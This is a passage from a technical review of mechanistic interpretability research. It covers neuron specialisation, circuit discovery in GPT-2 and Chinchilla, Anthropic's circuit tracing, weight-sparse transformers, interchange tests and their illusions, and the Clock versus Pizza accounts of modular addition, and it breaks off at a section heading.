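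The group also suspects that the router creates some of the apparent order. If a router sends mostly chemistry to one expert, its neurons will seem to specialise in chemistry because they rarely receive anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't tried this on the Goodfire model, whose router depends less on which token it receives, so the result may not carry over. They invited Goodfire to respond and plan to test the 90% estimate in a separate study.

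Bushnaq's warning about small rises in loss applies here too. A 2.9% increase may correspond to losing much more than 2.9% of the training. The 2.9% is also an average, so it could hide a large effect on a few unusual inputs.

### Whether larger networks are harder to read

Goodfire's results are evidence against the common view that size itself makes networks hard to understand. In Cammarata's vision models, extra neurons took on narrower functions, rather than each neuron combining more unrelated things and becoming less meaningful. He also reports results in models with trillions of weights that are similar to the Qwen3-32B estimates. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues had found related evidence in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons to detect a property such as the language of a text. Across models with 70 million to 6.9 billion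 weights, larger models tended to represent these properties with fewer neurons, although the pattern varied by property.

But a larger network still has more neurons to interpret for each token. inneratom-ai measured how many of the strongest neurons 23 open models had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. The number also rose with model size in the other three families of ordinary, single-MLP models.

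| Family | Weights, smallest to largest model | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These figures are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, because a neuron can be easy to describe and still be one of 286,000 that matter for a single word. But they mean nobody could follow the largest Gemma 3 model by hand, even with a perfect label on every neuron. Agents that write the labels reduce the work, but a person who wants to understand the result still needs some way to select or summarise the neurons.

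Cammarata's evidence concerns what individual neurons respond to, and even clear neurons would not rule out superposition in the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons, all writing to a residual stream with 5,376 entries. The directions they write in must overlap unless the great majority of them write combinations of the same few thousand things. In the tiny model that Turner and colleagues studied, interference from this kind of overlap produced connections that only did harm.

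If the Goodfire estimates are right, the first step of reverse-engineering would be much easier, because researchers could start from parts the model already has. They would still have to find out how those parts work together. A neuron labelled "Colorado" may help a model name the state's capital, choose a word in a weather report or complete the name of a university. A researcher can't tell from the label which of these the neuron is doing in a particular sentence.

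## Following a computation through a large transformer

A large transformer has too many connections to examine one by one, a single task is often spread over dozens of parts, and the connections that matter change with the prompt. Researchers therefore usually pick one narrow behaviour and look for its circuit, the parts and connections that produce it.

### Two early circuits

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 117 million weights, predicts which of two names should come next. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". A simple algorithm can solve this task by finding the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left.

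The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another but leaves its other effects alone. The replacement activations came from similar sentences with three unrelated names, which give no clue about who should receive the drink. Three heads in late layers directly raised the score of "Mary". The researchers then looked for the heads that influence those three, and repeated the search from there. They found 26 of the model's 144 heads this way and grouped them into seven classes.

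| Class of heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | Pass on the same position by attending to "went" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | At the final "to", steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
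| Negative name mover | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | Take over if the name movers stop working |

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". But they left the MLPs running and didn't explain them. The model could still do the task with any one MLP after the first layer removed, but not with all of them removed. The circuit therefore shows how attention moves information between words, but not what the MLPs contribute.

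The circuit also suggested a way to make the model favor the wrong name. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so inserting a sentence that mentions Mary again should disrupt it. Doing so raised the share of cases in which the wrong name scored higher from 0.7% to 23%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit. Researchers still use the task, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

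Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried similar methods on DeepMind's Chinchilla, which is about 600 times as large. The model's task was to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter from A to D. They studied only how the model gets from the right answer's text to its letter, not how it determines which answer is right. Smaller versions of Chinchilla, with 1 and 7 billion weights, chose the letter no better than chance.

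Of Chinchilla's 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. Some heads move information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads then use this information to attend to the matching letter and copy it.

The researchers found that the correct letter heads need only three dimensions to compare the letters, and guessed that these dimensions stand for "nth item in a list". Changing the punctuation between answers made no difference, which fits this guess. But when random letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads appeared to contribute nothing, and the model did badly. The label "nth item in a list" is therefore only partly right. The researchers also couldn't explain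 why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects overall.

Both models are long out of date, and newer methods automate much of the search, but the difficulties encountered in these studies remain.

### Parts that take over from one another

To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like ordinary name movers, while others had behaved differently, such as by copying both names equally.

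This is often called self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspect that it comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to function without them, but they didn't test this. A researcher who judged the name movers by the 5% drop would conclude that they hardly matter, although they contribute most to the model's answer when nothing is removed. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that similar behaviour had distorted their results on Chinchilla.

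Self-repair also means that a circuit can perform well and still be incomplete. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for a task and either is enough. A researcher who finds one of them will see it perform perfectly. To catch this, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and compared the results:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

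F is the average gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John", and it is 3.56 for the intact model. If K is the one circuit the researcher found, F drops to about zero for C but stays high for M.

The gap was small for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But when the researchers searched for the sets with the largest gap, they found some with a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire preference for the right name. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check. The worst sets they found mixed heads from several classes, and they couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

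### Rules of thumb instead of one algorithm

The algorithm for the indirect-object task can be described in one sentence. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for a similarly short algorithm in how Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta, does simple arithmetic, but instead found a large collection of rules of thumb.

One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68 = 158, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. If another neuron raised the scores of all numbers ending in 8, and a third raised those from 140 to 165, only 158 would get a boost from all three, even though no single neuron computes the exact answer.

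About 200 neurons in each middle or late layer (1.5% of the layer) were enough to keep the model's arithmetic accurate. For each of the four operations, the researchers tried to match the 3,200 most important neurons to simple patterns, such as a range of results or two odd inputs, and succeeded for 91%. Many descriptions are loose, because a match required only that the neuron's strongest prompts overlap with the pattern by more than 60%. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important for that operation alone.

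The multiplication programs for the 6502 must run their steps in a certain order, and anyone who knows the steps can predict the result. The neurons in Llama3-8B don't form such a sequence. A fair summary is that the model combines many rules of thumb, but predicting which sums it will get wrong requires knowing the exact range and strength of each rule, so a full account would have to list thousands of neurons.

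### Connections that change with the prompt

A chip's wiring and a transformer's weights are both fixed, but the transformer's attention heads route information between positions differently for each prompt. For the 14-token sentence about Mary and John, each head computes a number for how strongly each token attends to itself and to each earlier token. That makes 105 numbers per head and 15,120 across GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

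Other heads can control a head's attention weights. When Wang and colleagues patched the output of the four S-inhibition heads, the name movers paid more attention to "John" and less to "Mary". The names in the sentence therefore help determine which name the model copies. To predict a name mover's output, a researcher needs to know what directs its attention as well as what it copies.

The same head can also do different jobs. An induction head normally continues a repeated pattern by copying the word that followed last time. In the indirect-object circuit, induction heads instead help pass the position of the first "John" to later heads. This use is not predictable from their usual behaviour.

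### Facts with no rule behind them

Arithmetic follows rules, even if a model uses thousands of shortcuts to do it, but nothing in the name Michael Jordan implies basketball, so a model has to store that connection separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) examines how an 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%.

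The last steps are easy to describe. The words "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, while the name raises basketball's score and lowers football's. The early steps, where the model identifies the name, are much messier. They involve features for "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities, along with some that also respond to unrelated things, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

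The same general account might apply to a tennis player, but with different features and connections. A researcher could understand exactly how a model looks up facts and still need a very long list to describe the facts it stores. Elhage and colleagues ran into this problem in a one-layer model when they compared its tables to a large database.

### How hard the search is in theory

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether any fast method could be guaranteed to find circuits. One problem it studies is finding a set of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a particular input. There are far too many sets to try them all, so a fast method would have to avoid checking most of them.

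For many versions of the problem, the answer is almost certainly no. They are NP-hard, which means that no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Many versions also remain hard in two further senses:

- Restricting the networks doesn't help. For finding a sufficient circuit, the problem stays hard even for shallow networks.
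- Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help. No fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size, for example.

Like Rice's theorem, these results don't rule out that a particular trained network could be much easier to analyze. The proofs also cover only multi-layer perceptrons, although these are a major part of every transformer.

Adolfi and colleagues found that some less ambitious problems are easy, such as finding a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. A researcher could remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back, which takes at most one run per neuron. The resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, but the researcher knows that removing that last neuron will change the output.

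### Circuit tracing

Anthropic's circuit tracing avoids searching for one circuit that covers a whole task. It maps what a model does on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. Train a replacement for the MLPs. This is a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts what an MLP will output instead of rebuilding the activations it receives. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones.
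2. Run the original model on a prompt and freeze its attention patterns, as Elhage and colleagues did for models without MLPs. The scale factors that keep activations at a steady size are frozen too.
3. Add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The result now matches the original model exactly on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each feature contributes to every later one. With the attention patterns frozen, this is a simple product:

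   contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", it contributes 1. The total input to "say Austin" is the sum of all such contributions. Researchers then remove the features and connections that matter least to the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They group related features by hand, then test the resulting graph by changing features in the original model.

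The error nodes are necessary because the transcoder is a rough copy of the original model. Without them, the best transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on a test that left out the easiest predictions.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph shows both a memorised link between Dallas and Austin and a longer route that identifies the state first. In the longer route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and the two together activate "say Austin".

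The researchers then suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento.

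Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Freezing attention causes some of the failures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" but not that the model found it by matching the word "Aunt". Similarly, on multiple-choice questions, the task studied in Chinchilla, the graph shows the model copying "B" but not how it chose B.

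The transcoder fails on other prompts. When a request to write malware was typed with scrambled capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model may answer a question partly because it has switched off its "can't answer" features.

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one path to estimate roughly how large the answer is and another to work out its last digit. The first gives something near 92 and the second gives a 5, which together favour 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit.

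Between the features for the two numbers and those for their sum, the graph has "lookup" features, such as one for a 6 and a 9 as final digits. There is a mathematical reason for this extra step. A feature that only adds up separate inputs from the two numbers has a total input of

f(a, b) = p(a) + q(b)

It follows that f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4). If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which sums to 5, so no single feature of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" directly.

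These paths resemble the rules of thumb in Llama3-8B, but circuit tracing also shows how they build on one another. When the researchers considered only the features active on two-digit addition, most of the connections made sense across all 10,000 problems.

That didn't work for the model as a whole. Many of the largest weights linked features that seemed unrelated, like the harmful connections that Turner and colleagues found in their tiny model. Even a simple action can involve different features from one prompt to the next. The researchers found 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. The graphs therefore don't easily combine into a description of the model.

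The open-source library *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, now lets other researchers draw these graphs for any model with trained transcoders. Arora and colleagues found in 2026 that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be equally sparse, which may make transcoders unnecessary in some cases. Attention has been harder to deal with. Gao and colleagues credit a 2025 follow-up by Kamath and others with some progress in explaining why heads attend where they do, but note that the resulting circuits are usually complicated because the computation is spread over many heads.

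### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided much of this tangle by training transformers whose weights are mostly zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. To find the circuit for a task, they froze as many parts of the model as possible at their average values while keeping it accurate on that task.

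The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predict code equally well. One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP has one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. The model could still do the task when everything else was frozen, but removing these parts severely impaired it.

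Another circuit determines how deeply a list is nested, so that the model can close it with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough. The average shrinks as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. Unlike the trick with Mary's name, this failure would be hard to guess without knowing the algorithm.

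The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Making them larger eases the trade-off between readability and accuracy, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect to train a leading model this way.

Even the small circuits depend on choosing a task in advance. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses nine. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217.

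To study an existing dense model, the researchers trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that a sparse model can reveal something about a dense one.

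*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. Olah's hope that each weight could be understood as a connection between two meaningful things therefore looks realistic for networks trained to make this possible.

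### Dividing up the weights

A third approach leaves the original model alone and divides its weights into simpler pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum:

W ≈ u_1·v_1ᵀ + u_2·v_2ᵀ + u_3·v_3ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming activations point in one direction, v, and adds that amount of another direction, u, to the output. Together, the pieces add up to the model's own weights, apart from a small remainder. A transcoder instead learns new functions that imitate the model's, and these may reach the same output in a different way.

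A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs for each token. It is trained to select as few as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same when the other pieces are weakened or removed in any combination. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method uses random ones and also searches for those that change the output most. This helps researchers avoid overlooking backup pieces, which look unnecessary when removed one at a time.

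Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They found about 10,000 active pieces, with an average of 205 needed per token. Many pieces in the attention layers had a recognisable function, such as helping the model attend to the previous token, but were spread over several heads. A head may therefore be the wrong unit for describing attention, even though it is the obvious choice given the architecture. They also used their account to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emotions.

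The decomposition is far from exact. With only the pieces marked as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Despite the safeguard, a 20-step search for damaging combinations changed the output moderately and a 160-step search ruined it, though the researchers argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't desirable. The method needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested all the methods on the same objectives.

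*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies a more recent method to Qwen-3-8B, a model about 120 times as large. The method decomposes the model's weights and activations together and ties each piece of the weights to the features it reads or writes, which narrows the many possible ways to divide up a matrix. The paper reports that the method recovers mechanisms behind the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues had mapped by hand. This is a useful check because researchers already knew roughly what to look for, but they won't know that when they apply the method to a behaviour that nobody has explained.

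## How to tell whether a recovered algorithm is the right one

An engineer who has recovered a chip's design can test it by simulating it and comparing its outputs with the chip's on the same inputs. A researcher who proposes an algorithm for a neural network can also compare outputs, but a match is much weaker evidence because very different algorithms can produce the same outputs. On the 6502, for example, repeated addition and shift-and-add both multiply two numbers and give the same result.

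Overwriting a byte mid-run distinguished those two programs. Researchers test explanations of networks similarly. They change an intermediate value in the proposed algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether both outputs change in the same way.

### Swapping values between two runs

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a formal test, the interchange test. It requires a proposed algorithm A and a map that assigns each of A's variables, such as V, to a location L in the network N, such as a group of neurons. The researcher picks a base input b and a source input s, runs both systems on s, and records the values of V and L. Then the researcher runs both on b, but overwrites V and L with the recorded values. The proposal predicts that

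A(b, with V as it was on s) = N(b, with L as it was on s)

for every b and s. If this holds for all of the algorithm's variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description in which every change has the same effect as the matching change in the network.

Suppose a network adds three digits, x, y and z, and a researcher thinks it adds x and y first and stores the result at L. Geiger and colleagues use the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6). In the proposed algorithm, replacing the base's partial sum, 1 + 2, with the source's, 4 + 5, makes the output 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12 when its base values at L are replaced with those from the source, the proposal passes this test.

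This particular swap is weak evidence, though, because two rival proposals also predict 12. Changing the source to (5, 4, 9) separates them.

| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (5, 4, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and so a million pairs of base and source inputs. A language model has far too many pairs to test them all, so researchers test a sample and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the general theory, uses this score to measure how well an approximate explanation fits.

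The last row of the table shows the advantage of a swap over a probe. If no later layer uses the value of x + y at L, a probe might still read it perfectly, but a swap at L would leave the output at 6.

Geiger and colleagues also tried the test on networks that read pairs of sentences, such as "every silly professor sells not every book", and judge whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A model based on BERT, a transformer from 2018, was right 88% of the time, and swaps showed that it partly followed an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. A network with an older design was right 46% of the time and showed no such structure.

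A recovered algorithm often matches the network only partly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and compared several candidate algorithms that differed in which numbers the model had already added at a given layer. The paper also points out that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, because anyone can add useless steps to one that works.

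A variable may also be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method for this called distributed alignment search. It starts with arbitrary directions in activation space and adjusts them until swapping activations along them between inputs gives the outputs that the algorithm would produce. Because the directions are chosen to pass this test, they may not be the ones the network uses.

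### An edit that works through an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this problem in a network with three hidden units. It takes a number x and outputs the same number:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h_1 + 2·h_2 + 1·h_3

Only h_3 carries the number to the output. Unit h_1 also holds x but is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. Unit h_2 is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

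With a base of 1, h = (1, 0, 1), and with a source of 5, h = (5, 0, 5). Swapping h_3 changes the output to 5, as expected, but so does swapping along the direction halfway between h_1 and h_2. The two runs differ by 4 in h_1, which is disconnected from the output, and by 0 in h_2, which is normally dormant. The swap spreads this difference equally over both units, which gives h = (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5. This swap passes the interchange test perfectly, although the network normally uses only h_3, which still holds 1.

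Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object task, the S-inhibition heads send the name-mover heads a signal that marks which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues had found that the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the two groups of heads, contributes little. Makelov and colleagues nonetheless used distributed alignment search to look for a direction in that MLP that carries the position, and another in the residual stream after it. They then swapped activations between prompts with the two names in opposite order and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A loss of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

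| What they swapped | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Swapping a single direction in the MLP had a large effect, while swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the direction's effect also vanished when its disconnected part, which cannot affect the MLP's output, was removed. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. MLPs are especially prone to this illusion because they have more neurons than the residual stream has entries. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 entries, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space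 are disconnected.

The illusion may also explain why other researchers could change a fact by editing weights that apparently didn't store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant route.

Wu and colleagues replied that these effects can still be meaningful, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). That paper also criticizes the successful case, because even the direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole residual stream. Searching for the most effective direction can therefore exaggerate what the model does by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate an edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence of a mechanism, and ask for tests of alternative pathways before rating it as stronger evidence.

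### Many explanations of one small network

Even after a researcher rules out such illusions, several explanations may still fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could test a huge number of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

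They first looked for circuits by removing parts of the network and checking whether the rest still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, giving 45,543 explanations in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where swapping activations had the effect the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

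Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and a set of neurons. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

These numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR also has only four inputs, which allow just 16 pairs of base and source, each with a one-bit answer, so many wrong explanations can pass by chance. A task with more inputs should rule out more of them, but a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

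Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If an explanation is only meant to predict or control a network, several may be equally good. But someone judging whether a model would behave well in a new situation needs to know which explanation still holds there.

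### Maps that do the work themselves

The map between the algorithm and the network can also be too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible function can serve as the map, any algorithm that solves a task passes the interchange test on any network that solves it. Their theorem makes some further assumptions, mainly that:

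- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output
- the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

The proof relies on each input producing a distinct pattern of activations. A sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from this pattern, compute the values the algorithm's variables should have, and set activations that make the network give the required answer. The map therefore does the computation itself and uses the network's original activations only to identify the input.

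Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on Pythia, a family of open language models, using versions with 31 to 410 million weights. They tested an algorithm for the indirect-object task with one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a linear map, it came close to 100% only on the fully trained 410-million-weight model, which can do the task.

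The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from limited data or that the learned map will work on new inputs. The maps that Sutter and colleagues learned did work on held-out test examples. But on another task, one of the three algorithms they tried never scored much above 50%, probably because the map was still too simple.

A flexible map between an algorithm and a network can pass interchange tests even when the algorithm is wrong, a problem closely related to Putnam's claim that a rock runs every program. Interchange tests check what would happen in other situations, as Chalmers demanded, but a flexible map can still pass by mixing all the neurons in a layer. Chalmers also required separate parts of the algorithm to correspond to separate regions of the system, which would rule out such mixing. Requiring the map to be linear is a weaker restriction of the same kind.

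There is growing evidence that models store some information non-linearly, and a map restricted to being linear could miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be allowed to be. Comparing the score with that of an untrained network at least shows how much of the score comes from the map.

### Two algorithms for the same sum

Networks trained on the same task may use different algorithms, so choosing between explanations is a practical problem. Nanda and colleagues explained modular addition as adding two angles on a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method, which they call the Pizza algorithm.

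A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 both make 5, and the midpoint of each pair lies in the direction halfway between 2 and 3. 8 + 9 also makes 5, but the midpoint of that pair lies in the opposite direction. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network gets the sum by identifying the line.

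The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is that of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formulas for the score of a possible answer c show the same weakness:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite each other on a circle. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies, so numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

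Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. They also measured whether the right answer's score depends on the distance between a and b, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher values mean less dependence. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85, as expected if the first uses the Pizza algorithm and the second uses the Clock.

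Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are different algorithms. They downloaded one of each kind of network from Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons. In both networks, the inputs formed the disc produced by adding the two points, as in the Pizza method. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible but doesn't arise in practice. If they are right, part of the best-known explanation of a small transformer needs revising, even though ablations had supported it.

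The two studies mostly measured different things, so both may be partly right. The networks could share their early steps and still differ in how their final scores depend on a − b. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes both as versions of a more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is. For example, repeated addition and shift-and-add count as the same algorithm if the description is only "combines copies of the first number".

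### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can test their methods on networks whose algorithm they already know. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to attention and MLP layers.

One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Tracr compiles it into an MLP that marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, followed by an attention head that averages these marks. For "xacx", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Each variable has its own place in the residual stream, so a researcher knows what a correct explanation should contain.

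Trained networks are rarely as tidy as compiled models. To make compiled models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a step that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction program needed only 6 dimensions instead of 14. But when they compressed a program that sorts numbers, the model's layers produced different outputs, even though the model stayed almost perfectly accurate. It stored each item's target position as a single number instead of using a separate entry for each possible position, so the original program no longer described the network exactly.

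InterpBench, a set of test networks from Gupta and colleagues (2024), deals with this by training instead of compression. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) showed how to train a network so that swapping activations inside it has the same effects as the corresponding swaps in a chosen algorithm. InterpBench adds a penalty if parts outside the intended circuit affect the output. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), InterpBench provides 86 programs with matching transformers.

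The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) mainly uses ordinary language models, whose full algorithms nobody knows. It separately scores methods for finding circuits and methods for finding where a model stores a given variable. Distributed alignment search did best at finding variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. A method succeeds if swapping activations has the predicted effect, so a high-scoring method could still be finding illusions like the one in GPT-2's MLP.

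### When the score prefers the worse circuit

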